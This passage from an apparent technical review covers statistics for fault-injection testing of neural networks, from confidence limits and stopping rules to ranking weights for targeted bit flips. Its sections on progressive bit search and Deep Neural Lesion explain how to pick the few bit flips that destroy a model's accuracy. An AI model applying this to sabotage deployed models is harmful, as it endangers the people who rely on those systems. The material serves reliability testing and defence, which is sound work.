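When a campaign finds no critical fault, the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero. The correct upper limit is easy to derive. If a share *u* of the fault population is critical, one random injection misses the critical faults with probability 1 − *u*, and *n* injections all miss them with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the *u* for which this probability is 5%:

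(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *u*) = −2.996. For small *u*, ln(1 − *u*) is almost exactly −*u*, so *u* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients without a death.

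If 16,625 injections into ResNet-20 produced no critical fault, the upper limit on the critical fault rate would be 0.018%, or about 3,100 of the 17.2 million possible faults. The same result on Kimi K3 would allow about two billion critical bit flips. Because the limit on the rate hardly depends on population size, the limit on the number of critical faults grows in proportion to the population. Neither limit measures how much damage the remaining faults could do.

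The 3 in the rule comes from the 95% confidence level. White, in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, applies the exact formula to faults that a flight-control system fails to detect, and argues that the confidence level should match the requirement, so showing that a failure has a probability below one in a billion should take a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. The numerator then rises from 3 to 20.7, and establishing the same limit takes about seven times as many injections.

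The method extends to campaigns that find a critical fault. With one, the upper limit solves

(1 − *u*)ⁿ + *n* · *u* · (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

which gives about 4.7/*n*. (White prints this equation without the factor *u* in the second term, which must be a slip.) A tester who planned for zero critical faults and found one therefore needs 58% more injections to support the original claim, and has to find no further critical fault among them.

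Adding the upper limits for separate layers gives too high a limit for the whole network. Suppose the 16,625 injections in ResNet-20 are spread across its 20 layers in proportion to layer size, and none is critical. The rule then gives an upper limit of about 3,100 critical faults for each layer, whatever its size, because smaller layers get proportionally fewer injections. These limits add up to 62,000, twenty times the limit for the whole network from the same data. All 20 layers would have to be at their upper limits at once, which is far less likely than 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when people combine risks.

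*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a conservative 95% limit may backfire when it is used in a later calculation. For instance, an engineer who protects the layers with the highest upper limits may simply protect those with the fewest injections. For that decision, a best estimate of each layer's critical fault rate, with its uncertainty, would be more useful than a limit.

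### What counts as one observation

All these intervals assume *n* independent observations. Testers usually run each fault on many inputs, and the results for one fault are not independent, since a flip that ruins one answer often ruins most of the others. Testing one fault on 10,000 images therefore gives far fewer than 10,000 independent observations.

This problem is easy to avoid if the tester gives each fault a single label, critical or not critical. Then *n* is the number of faults, and the number of images doesn't enter the formula. Mistakes are more likely when the tester reports the average share of wrong answers over all runs, as Geissler and colleagues did.

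Suppose a tester injects 1,000 random faults and runs each on the same 10,000 images. Ten of the faults cause wrong answers on 90% of the images and the others have no effect, so the average error rate is 0.9%. Treating the ten million runs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.006 percentage points. But the average depends almost entirely on how many bad faults are in the sample, and another sample of 1,000 might easily have included six or fourteen.

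The correct calculation uses one number per fault, *d*ᵢ, the share of images that fault *i* makes the network get wrong. The estimate is the mean of the *d*ᵢ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* = 1,000 is the number of faults. This gives a margin of 0.56 percentage points, about 95 times the naive margin. The ten million runs contain as much information about the average as roughly 1,100 independent runs.

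Using more images per fault would barely reduce the margin. If the tester had run each of the 1,000 faults on only one randomly chosen image, the expected margin would have been 0.59 points instead of 0.56. For estimating an average, testing new faults is nearly always a better use of runs. Many images per fault are necessary for other tasks, such as deciding whether a particular fault lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point.

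With only ten bad faults, a symmetric margin is itself a rough approximation. A bootstrap over faults avoids it:

1. Draw 1,000 faults from the 1,000 tested, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each fault's results on all its images together.
3. Calculate the average share of wrong answers in the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

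In the example, the interval runs from about 0.36% to 1.53%, extending further above the estimate than below it. However, the bootstrap can't produce a kind of fault that the campaign never found. If no injected fault did harm, no resample will contain a harmful fault either, and the tester has to use the rule of three again.

Resampling only the faults supports a claim about those 10,000 images. To extend the claim to future images, the tester should resample the images too, because they are also a sample.

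LLMFI, the fault injector used in the 2026 language-model study by Huang and colleagues, uses the opposite design. Each test question gets its own ten random faults, one per run. The runs are therefore grouped by question, because some questions are easier to disturb than others.

HumanEval has 164 programming problems, each run ten times per setting, for a total of 1,640 runs. For Phi, one of the three main models, weight faults during prompt processing lowered accuracy from 54.27% to 50.61%, a net loss of about 60 correct answers. The 95% margin on this 3.7-point drop depends on how the losses are distributed across problems, which the average accuracy doesn't show. Assuming that no wrong answer became correct, the margin is about 0.9 points if the losses are spread evenly over the problems, and about 2.9 points if they come from six problems that failed in all ten runs.

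The right analysis for LLMFI's design is to calculate each problem's drop from its fault-free answer, then bootstrap over problems, keeping each problem's ten runs together. This method supports a claim about similar problems. For a claim about these 164 problems only, the tester would resample the ten runs within each problem.

Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests in their text or tables. The larger drops, like the one on HumanEval, would probably be statistically significant, but the smallest differences are harder to interpret. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, their table shows Phi scoring 82.87% with weight faults injected after the first word of the answer, slightly above its fault-free 82.82%. (Their text gives 82.71% for the same setting.) They attribute such differences to noise in extracting the answers, which is plausible, but an interval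 would show how large a difference noise can produce.

The average may also not weight all stored bits equally. Huang and colleagues describe picking a location within a submodule of an arbitrary block of the model. If the program chooses the submodule before the weight, a weight in a small submodule is more likely to receive a fault than one in a large submodule.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, instead injected thousands of random faults while running a single input. They flipped bits in a graphics processor's registers rather than in stored weights, and each run was too slow for them to use whole test sets. For tasks scored by accuracy, they chose one question that the intact model always answered correctly. Because the input is fixed and each run has a new random fault, the runs are independent, so a Wilson interval is valid for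 that input only.

Such a result may not hold for other inputs. In *Towards Accurate Estimation of Error Sensitivity in Computer Systems*, Ayatolahi (2021) injected faults into ordinary programs and found that the share causing undetected wrong output depended strongly on the input. For a checksum program, that share differed by 30% between an empty input and one of 99 characters.

Even independent runs can contain very few events. Chai and colleagues made 500 runs for each bit position and report that, in the Llama 3.2 family, the rate of silent wrong outputs was 24.2% for the top exponent bit, 95.8 times the rate for the low-order bits, which implies a low-order rate of about 0.25%. If that figure pools the four low positions they tested in one model, it is based on five wrong outputs in 2,000 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval for five in 2,000 is 0.08% to 0.58%, so the true ratio could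 be anywhere from about 40 to 300. The top exponent bit is clearly far worse, but there are too few events to give the ratio to three significant figures.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Iterative campaigns tend to stop when their estimate is too low, so their intervals can miss the true rate more often than the confidence level allows. In an extreme case, a tester checks after 100 injections and stops if the normal margin is below 0.1 percentage points. By then, 37% of campaigns will have found no critical fault if the true rate is 1%. Their margin is zero, so they stop with a nominal 95% interval that contains only zero and misses the true rate. The effect is much milder in the iterative campaigns of Ruospo and colleagues, which start with several hundred injections.

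The problem is worse if the tester checks the interval repeatedly and stops once it supports a conclusion, such as "the rate is below 1%". Each additional check raises the probability that at least one interval excludes the true rate. With five equally spaced checks at 95% confidence, that probability is about 14%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks increases.

If the number of checks is fixed in advance, a simple repair is to divide the permitted error among them. With five checks at 99% confidence, the chance of at least one error is at most 5%. The constant *t* rises from 1.96 to 2.58, so reaching a given margin of error takes about 73% more injections if the campaign runs to the last check.

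Confidence sequences, also called sequential intervals, let the tester stop at any check for any reason, without fixing the number of checks in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per check, that all contain the true rate in at least 95% of campaigns. One simple version allows an error probability of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)) at check *k*, which is 2.5% at the first check, 0.83% at the second and 0.42% at the third. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. With a Clopper–Pearson interval at each check, the guarantee holds for rare faults too.

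At the tenth check, this interval is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. A tester who checks at 1,000 injections and again each time the sample doubles will have made 512,000 injections by the tenth check. Better constructions exist, but this one needs only standard software.

Two other approaches avoid repeated checking of the interval. A tester can use a small pilot campaign to guess *p*, calculate the sample size, discard the pilot results and draw a fresh sample of exactly that size. Alternatively, the tester can keep injecting faults until a set number have proved critical. Stopping at 400 critical faults gives a relative margin of about 10% at any low rate. The estimate should then be 399/(*n* − 1) rather than 400/*n*, which is slightly too high because the campaign always ends on a critical fault. The campaign also needs a cap on *n*, since a robust network may never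 produce 400 critical faults.

### Comparing two models

Suppose 10,000 injections into model A find 30 critical faults, and a separate 10,000 into model B find 50. The rates differ by 0.20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 0.17, so the interval for the difference just excludes zero. This is evidence that the rates differ, even though their individual 95% Wilson intervals overlap, running from 0.21% to 0.43% for A and from 0.38% to 0.66% for B.

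For independent samples like these, Ayatolahi recommends a chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test, with Fisher's being safer when the counts are very small. Ayatolahi's campaigns had 12,000 injections each, giving each a margin of error of at most 0.89 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin on a difference between two campaigns is about 1.27 points, because both estimates contribute error.

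Pairing can make the comparison much sharper. If A and B have the same architecture and number format, for example because B is a retrained version of A, the tester can use the same random seed to generate one list of fault sites for both. Suppose that 25 of the 10,000 shared sites are critical in both models, five only in A and 25 only in B. The totals are again 30 and 50. McNemar's test, which Ayatolahi recommends for paired results, uses only the sites where the models differ:

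(25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) = 13.3

If the models were equally vulnerable, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The margin of error on the difference falls from 0.17 to 0.11 points without extra injections. A shared seed doesn't help when the models have different architectures, because the same random number selects unrelated weights. Testers can still run both models on the same inputs and compare the results input by input.

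A significant difference in failure rates can still be misleading if the fault populations differ in size. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) demonstrated this in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* with a program that prints "Hi". A fault there is a flip of one memory bit at one moment of the run. When they added four instructions that do nothing, the share of harmless faults rose from 62.5% to 75%. The same 48 faults still caused failures, and the longer run had only added harmless ones.

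They found the same effect in a real protection scheme that used checksums and duplicated data. In one test program, SYNC2, protection raised the share of harmless faults from 87.07% to 98.76%, but it also raised the number of faults that caused a failure from 85.5 million to 502 million. The protected version ran about 32 times as long and used nearly twice the memory, so its fault population was 61 times larger. If faults strike each bit at a constant rate, the protected program fails almost six times as often per run.

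Schirmeier and colleagues therefore compare estimated numbers of critical faults rather than rates:

ratio = (*N*_B · *x*_B/*n*_B) / (*N*_A · *x*_A/*n*_A)

The correction matters for neural networks too. ResNet-20's failure rate of 1.16% is slightly higher than MobileNetV2's 1.11%, but multiplying by population size gives about 199,000 critical faults for ResNet-20 and 1.57 million for MobileNetV2. On the same memory hardware, MobileNetV2 would have harmful weight faults nearly eight times as often. The same issue arises when comparing number formats. If each weight has one critical bit, the failure rate is 3.1% in a 32-bit format and 12.5% in an 8-bit one, although the number of critical bits is the same.

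This ratio also needs an interval, which Schirmeier and colleagues do not address. For rare faults in independent samples, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/*x*_A + 1/*x*_B). With 30 critical faults in A, 50 in B and populations of equal size, the ratio is 1.67, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.62. If B's population is twice as large, the ratio and both limits double, because population sizes have no sampling error.

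The other two pitfalls that Schirmeier and colleagues describe arise when testers save time by grouping equivalent faults. If a program writes a bit once and reads it much later, a flip at any moment in between has the same effect, so one experiment can represent the whole group. The first pitfall is to count each group once, whatever its size, which put the share of harmless faults in the unprotected SYNC2 at 53.83% instead of 87.07%. The second is to draw groups with equal probability, which overrepresents faults from small groups. Drawing uniformly from the original faults avoids this bias, and testers can still reuse a result when two sampled faults belong to the same group.

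Testers who compare models by their estimated number of critical faults can also safely skip the half of all stuck-at faults that change nothing. Skipping them doubles ResNet-20's failure rate and halves its fault population, so the estimate stays at 199,000 critical faults. The comparison with another model is therefore fair even if that model's tester skipped nothing.

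## How weights are ranked for targeted injection

A uniform sample will usually miss the worst faults if there are only a few of them. If ten of ResNet-20's 17,174,144 stuck-at faults were catastrophic, a campaign of 16,625 random injections would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. In targeted selection, the tester instead scores every fault site by predicted damage and injects faults at the highest-scoring sites first.

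### The slope and curvature of the loss

Most scores start from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient *g* of a weight is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. If a fault changes the weight by Δ*w*, the first-order estimate of the damage is

Δ*L* ≈ *g* · Δ*w*

Estimating a weight's importance from its gradient takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network (the calculation used in training) gives the gradients of all weights. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a bit flip can change a weight by a large amount. Training also pushes gradients towards zero, so in a well-trained network the estimate is close to zero even for very important weights.

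The second-order estimate adds a term for the curvature *h*, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

Δ*L* ≈ *g* · Δ*w* + ½ · *h* · (Δ*w*)²

A simple example is a model with a single weight, *w*, whose output is *w*. The correct output is 0.5, the loss is (*w* − 0.5)², and training stopped at *w* = 0.51, where the gradient is 0.02 and the curvature is 2.

| Change to the weight | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True change in loss |
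|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.511 | +0.00002 | +0.000021 | +0.000021 |
| 0.51 to −0.51 (sign flip) | −0.02 | +1.02 | +1.02 |

For the sign flip, the first-order estimate predicts a slight decrease in loss, but the loss rises by 1.02. The second-order estimate is exact here only because this loss is a parabola. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is common for classifiers, flipping the sign of *w* = 2 raises the loss by 2.00. The first-order estimate of this rise is 0.48, and the second-order estimate is 1.32. Neither estimate is useful for an exponent flip that turns a weight into 10³⁸.

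In a network with many weights, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-20 it would have 72 billion entries. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, avoid building it. They compute only its *k* largest eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ and the matching eigenvectors *v*ᵢ, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. This takes repeated passes over a batch of data, but time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of weights. With **w** for the list of all weights, the scores are

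**s** = Σ *λ*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · **w**) *v*ᵢ

The sum approximates the Hessian multiplied by the weights. It doesn't estimate the damage from a particular flip, because that would require the weight's own curvature and the size of the flip. Weng and colleagues rank the top bits of all weights first, in order of score, then all the second bits, and so on.

The rankings were checked against exhaustive injection. One test network has 12,720 weight bits and compresses sensor data inside a particle detector at CERN. Another classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the score orders the bits exactly by the damage that faults in them cause, and 0 means no relation.

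| Ranking | Detector network, all bits | Detector network, top bits | CIFAR-10 network, all bits | CIFAR-10 network, top bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit position, then storage order | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Bit position, then gradient | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Bit position, then Hessian score | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

For the Hessian score on the detector network's top bits, the paper's text gives 0.51 but its chart gives 0.75. Over all bits, the Hessian score adds little to bit position. It helps more when comparing bits at the same position, but it can fail there too. Among the lowest bits of the CIFAR-10 network, the Hessian score reaches 0.62, while storage order reaches 0.80. Storage order isn't based on the loss, but it lists the layers from first to last, so the most likely explanation is that a weight's layer predicts much of the damage in this network.

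### Magnitude and layer position

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, rank weights by size and layer alone. Their method, Deep Neural Lesion, selects the largest weights in the first ten layers and flips their sign bits. The second-order estimate supplies a rationale. After training, *g* is close to zero, and a sign flip changes *w* by −2*w*, so

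Δ*L* ≈ ½ · *h* · (−2*w*)² = 2*hw*²

If *h* is about the same for all weights in a layer, faults in the largest weights do the most damage. The score is then |*w*|, so the program only has to read and sort the weights. It needs no data and never runs the network.

However, curvature can differ greatly between layers, so ranking weights by magnitude across the whole network can miss the most damaging ones. ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, has its largest weights in the later layers. Flipping the sign of the network's largest weight removed 0.13% of its original accuracy, while flipping the largest one in the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

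Galil and colleagues suggest that errors in early layers do more harm because they pass through every later layer and can grow, though they offer this as motivation, not proof. The rule fails for Qwen3-4B, a language model they tested on 50 maths questions. Thirty sign flips in its first five blocks removed only 2.3% of its accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the opposite pattern, losing all its accuracy after two flips in the first five blocks, compared with seven chosen from all layers.

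A variant of the method adds one forward and one backward pass on a random input:

*s* = |*w*| + |*wg* + ½*w*²*g*²|

Here *g* is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, since there is no loss to differentiate without data, and *g*² stands in for the curvature. The two parts of the score have different units, so their balance depends on how the network scales its outputs. The extra information usually helped on image classifiers, but it can hurt. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with flips allowed in all layers, choosing weights by this score did not remove 90% of the accuracy within 100 flips.

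### Gradients with a trial of each candidate

Progressive bit search uses gradients to nominate candidates and then tries them out. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, designed it for weights stored as integers. The gradient of a single bit is the gradient of its weight times the amount that the bit contributes. For a bit worth 2ⁱ steps, with a scale factor *c*, that is

∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = *g* · 2ⁱ · *c*

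with a minus sign for the top bit, which counts negatively. Each round of the search selects one flip:

1. Run a batch of inputs and calculate the gradient of every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest absolute gradient, and flip it only if the gradient predicts a higher loss.
3. Measure the actual loss on the same batch, then restore the bit.
4. Compare the layers and keep the flip that gave the highest loss.

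The next round starts from the damaged network, so the gradients take earlier flips into account. Rakin and colleagues used 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. They needed no labels, because the search measures loss against the intact network's own outputs. Presumably they used only its top predicted class for each image, because if the targets were its full output probabilities, the loss would start at its minimum and every gradient would be zero.

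Finding ten bit flips in the 20-layer ResNet-20 takes ten backward passes and about 210 forward passes over the batch. Trying every bit of an 8-bit version once would take 2.1 million trials.

Only one bit per layer gets a trial, so the trials can correct the gradient's errors in comparing layers but not in comparing bits within a layer. Suppose a weight is stored as 5, its gradient is 0.001 per step and its curvature is 0.0001 per step squared. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128 steps. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is −0.128, so the search does not flip this bit. At best it flips the next bit, which raises the weight by 64 steps. With the curvature included, that flip raises the loss by 0.27, while flipping the top bit would have raised it by 0.69.

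The ranking also depends on the choice of loss. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) kept the search but replaced the overall loss with ones that measure a specific mistake, such as classifying hens as geese. They report that the original search lowers overall accuracy but fails to produce a chosen error. A tester worried about one dangerous confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, therefore needs a score based on that confusion.

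### Activation size

In a linear layer, each weight multiplies one incoming value, called an activation. If the activation is *x* and the weight changes by Δ*w*, the layer's output changes by *x* · Δ*w*. The same fault therefore does more immediate damage where activations are large. *Rotated Robustness* scores each input channel *j* by its peak activation over all the tokens *i* in a set of ordinary text:

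*m*ⱼ = maxᵢ |*x*ᵢⱼ|

Scoring channels requires only forward passes, with no labels or gradients. All the weights applied to a channel share its score, so a tester still needs the bit position to rank individual faults.

The score fits the OPT-125M collapses well. The single bit flips that researchers traced as able to wreck the model all affected weights that took input from the same channel. Activations in that channel reached about 6, while those in the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same change to a weight could therefore cause an output error about 30 times larger in that channel than in the surrounding ones.

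Activation size is one ingredient of the gradient. For a weight in a linear layer,

*g* = Σ *x*ᵢ · *δ*ᵢ, summed over tokens,

where *δ*ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output for token *i*. In a trained network, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so *g* can be near zero even when some of the activations are huge. The peak activation doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out *δ*ᵢ, which reflects what the rest of the network does with the error.

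This omission can reverse a ranking. Suppose weight A has a peak activation of 6, and the next layer multiplies its output by 0.01. Weight B has a peak activation of 0.2, and the next layer multiplies its output by 1. If both weights change by 1, the error after the next layer is 0.06 for A and 0.2 for B. *Rotated Robustness* notes that the relation holds for one layer and does not bound the error in the model's final output. The score can also miss a channel that becomes active only on unusual inputs, such as text in a language absent from the sample.

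### Why the bit matters as well as the weight

A score for each weight is incomplete because the effect of a fault also depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit integer, flipping a bit changes the weight half as much as flipping the next higher bit, so with each lower bit the first-order estimate halves and the curvature term is divided by four.

Ranking all top bits ahead of all second bits is also wrong. Suppose weight A has 100 times the curvature of weight B, and both gradients are zero. Flipping A's third-highest bit moves it by 32 steps, for a damage of 100 · 32² = 102,400 in arbitrary units. Flipping B's top bit moves it by 128 steps, for a damage of 128² = 16,384. A's third bit does about six times more damage, so it should rank first. In Weng and colleagues' detector network, some second and third bits did more damage than the top bits of other weights, and they acknowledge that their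 ranking cannot place such bits correctly. Scoring each bit separately, using the actual change in the weight, can rank them correctly.

In floating-point formats, whether flipping the sign bit or the top exponent bit does more damage depends on the network. Galil and colleagues tried both on selected weights in image classifiers. In EfficientNet-B0, ten sign flips removed 95.8% of the accuracy and ten exponent flips removed 37.4%. In ResNet-18, the figures were 70.6% and 99.9%. The exponent results may be weaker in some cases because selection by magnitude favours large weights, and flipping the top exponent bit shrinks any weight of magnitude 2 or more almost to zero.

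In the three language models tested, a single selected exponent flip reduced accuracy to zero. A tester who considered only sign bits because of the EfficientNet-B0 results would have underestimated how vulnerable these models are.

### Binary search over bit positions

In *BinFI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) inject faults into a few bits of each value, rather than predicting damage, and infer the results for the other bits. They target the outputs of a network's operations, such as convolutions, not stored weights, because they assume error correction protects the memory.

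The method handles the 0 bits and the 1 bits separately, since flipping them moves the value in opposite directions. If a value has 16 zero bits, the method first flips the middle one. If the result is critical, the method counts all higher zero bits as critical too and continues in the lower half. If not, it counts all lower zero bits as harmless and continues in the upper half. About four tests locate the boundary between critical and harmless bits.

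For 32-bit values, BinFI needed about 20% as many injections as testing every bit, and it needs a smaller share for wider formats. In one network, going from 32 to 64 bits raised the number of injections for exhaustive testing from 31,744 to 64,512, but BinFI's only from 5,531 to 6,660. Across four networks for tasks such as steering and reading traffic signs, with ten inputs each, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits on average, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical.

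The inference assumes that the error at the output is monotonic, meaning that a larger change to a value never causes a smaller error at the end. With *E*(*x*) for the output error after a change of *x*, the condition is

|*E*(*x*)| ≥ |*E*(*y*)| whenever *x* > *y* > 0, or *x* < *y* < 0.

Multiplication by a fixed weight satisfies it, and so does ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. But a fault can reach the output by several paths that partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give the example

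*E*(*x*) = 2 · max(*x* − 1, 0) − max(*x*, 0)

A change of 2 gives an error of 2 − 2 = 0, while a change of 0.5 gives an error of −0.5. If the program tests the larger change first, it finds no harm and wrongly counts the smaller change as harmless.

Such cases were rare in most of the networks they tested. The exception was a version of AlexNet with local response normalisation, an older technique that divides each value by a measure of its neighbours, so that a larger input can produce a smaller output. BinFI still found 98.8% of the critical bits in this network, but nearly a quarter of the bits it flagged were harmless.

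Weng and colleagues applied the same search to stored weights. In the detector network, it missed 676 of the 8,080 bits whose flips raised the error, or 8.4%. They report 5%, which is the share of all 12,720 bits. One likely reason for the misses is that a stored weight multiplies many different activations, so its error reaches the output by more paths. Their criterion was also strict, since they counted any rise above the normal average error.

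BinFI also doesn't rank the weights. It finds a boundary within each weight but doesn't measure how much damage the bits above that boundary do. To be sure of covering the most damaging 1% of bits in the detector network, a tester would have to go through about 41% of all bits in BinFI's order, compared with about 18% in the Hessian order. Since BinFI's search visits every weight, testing Kimi K3 would take at least 2.8 trillion injections.

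### Models trained on a few injections

A tester can also combine several scores by fitting a statistical model to real injection results. The tester injects a few thousand random faults, records which were critical, and describes each fault by features such as its bit position, layer, weight magnitude, gradient and peak activation. A simple choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a fault is critical as

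*P* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …

The *x* values are the features, and the program fits the coefficients *a* to the recorded outcomes. It can then score millions of untested faults without running the network for each one.

Such models are hard to train and easy to overrate because critical faults are rare. At ResNet-20's failure rate of 1.16%, 5,000 injections produce only about 58 critical examples, and a model that labels every fault harmless is right 98.84% of the time. A better model that caught 90% of critical faults and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would be right 98.9% of the time, which is barely higher. It would flag about 349,000 of ResNet-20's faults, and only 51% of those would be critical. For targeted injection, the useful measures are the share of critical faults the model finds and the share of flagged faults that are critical.

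The model can also fail on kinds of fault absent from its training sample. If only one channel in a thousand has extreme activations, a few thousand random injections would include just a few faults in such channels, and perhaps none in a high bit. Weng and colleagues accept that published models of this kind are fairly accurate, but object that each new network needs a new model and new injections to train it.

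### Flips that cancel or reinforce each other

All these scores rate one fault at a time, but worst-case damage concerns a set of faults. For two flips, the second-order estimate contains an extra term:

Δ*L* ≈ (estimate for flip 1) + (estimate for flip 2) + *h*₁₂ · Δ*w*₁ · Δ*w*₂

Here *h*₁₂ is the Hessian entry for that pair of weights. If the last term is positive, the two flips together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, they partly cancel.

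Galil and colleagues explain how two sign flips can cancel within a kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolution slides across an image. An edge detector, for example, might multiply the brightness of two neighbouring pixels by weights of +2 and −2.

| Pixels | Intact kernel (+2, −2) | One sign flip (−2, −2) | Two sign flips (−2, +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (flat area) | 0 | −40 | 0 |
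| 10 and 4 (edge) | 12 | −28 | −12 |

After one flip, the kernel responds strongly to flat areas and no longer detects edges. After the second flip, it ignores flat areas again and detects edges with the opposite sign, which leaves later layers more to work with. On average over many image patches, the squared error from the two flips is

4 · ( *w*₁² · E[*x*₁²] + *w*₂² · E[*x*₂²] + 2*w*₁*w*₂ · E[*x*₁*x*₂] )

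where E stands for the average. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so E[*x*₁*x*₂] is positive. If the weights have opposite signs, the last term is negative and reduces the error.

The effect also occurs in complete networks, such as the image classifier MobileNetV3-Large. Flipping the signs of its two highest-ranked weights removed 81.3% of the accuracy. Also flipping the next-largest weight, which was in the same kernel as one of them, reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%. Flipping the next one from a different kernel instead raised the loss to 94.0%. Deep Neural Lesion therefore allows at most one flip per kernel in convolutional networks.

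Progressive bit search handles interactions more generally by recalculating the gradients after each flip, but it still chooses one flip at a time. Suppose flip A alone lowers accuracy by five points, and flips B and C alone lower it by four each. A with either B or C lowers it by six points, while B and C together lower it by 15. The search picks A first and reaches only a six-point drop after two flips, because it never tests B and C together without A.

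The results of Rakin and colleagues show signs of this. In one of their 60 runs on CIFAR-10 networks, the search made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, because it flipped one bit and later flipped it back. That change was harmful at first but became worth undoing after other flips. In five runs on a 4-bit ResNet-44, each with a different sample of images, the search needed between 14 and 50 flips to bring accuracy close to chance. The bits chosen in the 50-flip run were clearly far from the most damaging set.

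Testing all pairs would find the best one, but ResNet-20's 8.6 million bits form about 37 trillion pairs. Such a search is practical only among a short list of candidates, and B and C may not be on it if their individual scores are low.

### Scores borrowed from pruning

Several of these formulas come from pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. A pruning score estimates the damage from setting a weight to zero, so Δ*w* = −*w*. For a fault, Δ*w* depends on which bit flips. For example, removing a weight stored as 0 in a signed 8-bit integer changes nothing, so a sensible pruning score for it is zero. But flipping its top bit turns it into −128, the largest magnitude any weight in the layer can have.

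An explanation method divides responsibility for an answer among the parts of the network that produced it. Using one to rank weights would mislead a tester about a weight of zero, which contributed nothing to the answer but can still be a critical fault site.

The two kinds of score agree best for sign flips. A sign flip changes a weight by −2*w*, twice the change from removing it, so weights that are important to keep are often also dangerous to flip. This probably explains much of why ranking by magnitude works in Deep Neural Lesion. The formula borrowed for its one-pass variant, *wg* + ½*w*²*g*², estimates the effect of adding *w* to the weight, which doubles it instead of flipping its sign. For a sign flip, the same approximation gives −2*wg* + 2*w*²*g*². If *wg* is 1 for one weight and −1 for another, the first formula gives sizes of 1.5 and 0.5, while the second gives 0 and 4, which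 reverses the ranking. When *wg* is close to zero, the two formulas rank weights almost identically.

In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues also borrow a gradient-based pruning score, but they use it to choose which weights to protect from memory errors rather than to compress the network. They treat the score as a proxy for fault injections that would take too long to run.

Galil and colleagues compared several pruning scores on 48 image classifiers and found that no single ingredient of the scores worked on every network. Some networks resisted flips chosen by magnitude but were vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature, and others showed the reverse. Before relying on a score for a new network, a tester should therefore inject faults at some low-scoring sites as well as high-scoring ones. If faults at the low-scoring sites are just as harmful, the score does not predict damage in that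 network.

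## Using importance scores without biasing the estimate

A good importance score helps a tester find critical faults, but a campaign that injects mostly high-scoring faults causes harm far more often than random hardware errors would. Some studies, such as *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023), report only the hit rate. If the program records the probability of drawing each fault, the tester can also use the same injections to estimate the failure rate under random errors.

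Suppose a network has 1,000,000 possible faults, of which 100 are critical, so its failure rate is 0.01%. The 10,000 faults with the highest importance scores include 90 of the critical ones. The tester has time for 10,000 injections and randomly draws 5,000 faults from this group and 5,000 from the other 990,000.

The top-group sample contains 45 critical faults on average, a hit rate of 0.9%, which is 90 times the failure rate. The second sample contains 0.05 on average, so about 95% of campaigns find none there. Pooling the two samples gives a hit rate of 0.45%, which is still 45 times too high. A larger campaign with the same split would give the same inflated figure more precisely.

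The hit rate also depends on how the tester divides the injections between the top group and the rest. With 9,000 injections in the top group and 1,000 in the rest, the same network would have a hit rate of 0.81%. A difference in hit rate between two networks may therefore be due only to the ranking or the split.

### Importance weights

To remove the bias, the program counts each result in proportion to how under-represented its fault is in the sample. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that a given draw picks fault *i*. Under uniform sampling, this would be 1/*N*. The importance weight of the fault is the ratio of the two:

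*ω*ᵢ = (1/*N*) / *π*ᵢ

With *c*ᵢ equal to 1 for a critical fault and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate of the failure rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) · Σ *ω*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, summed over the *n* draws.

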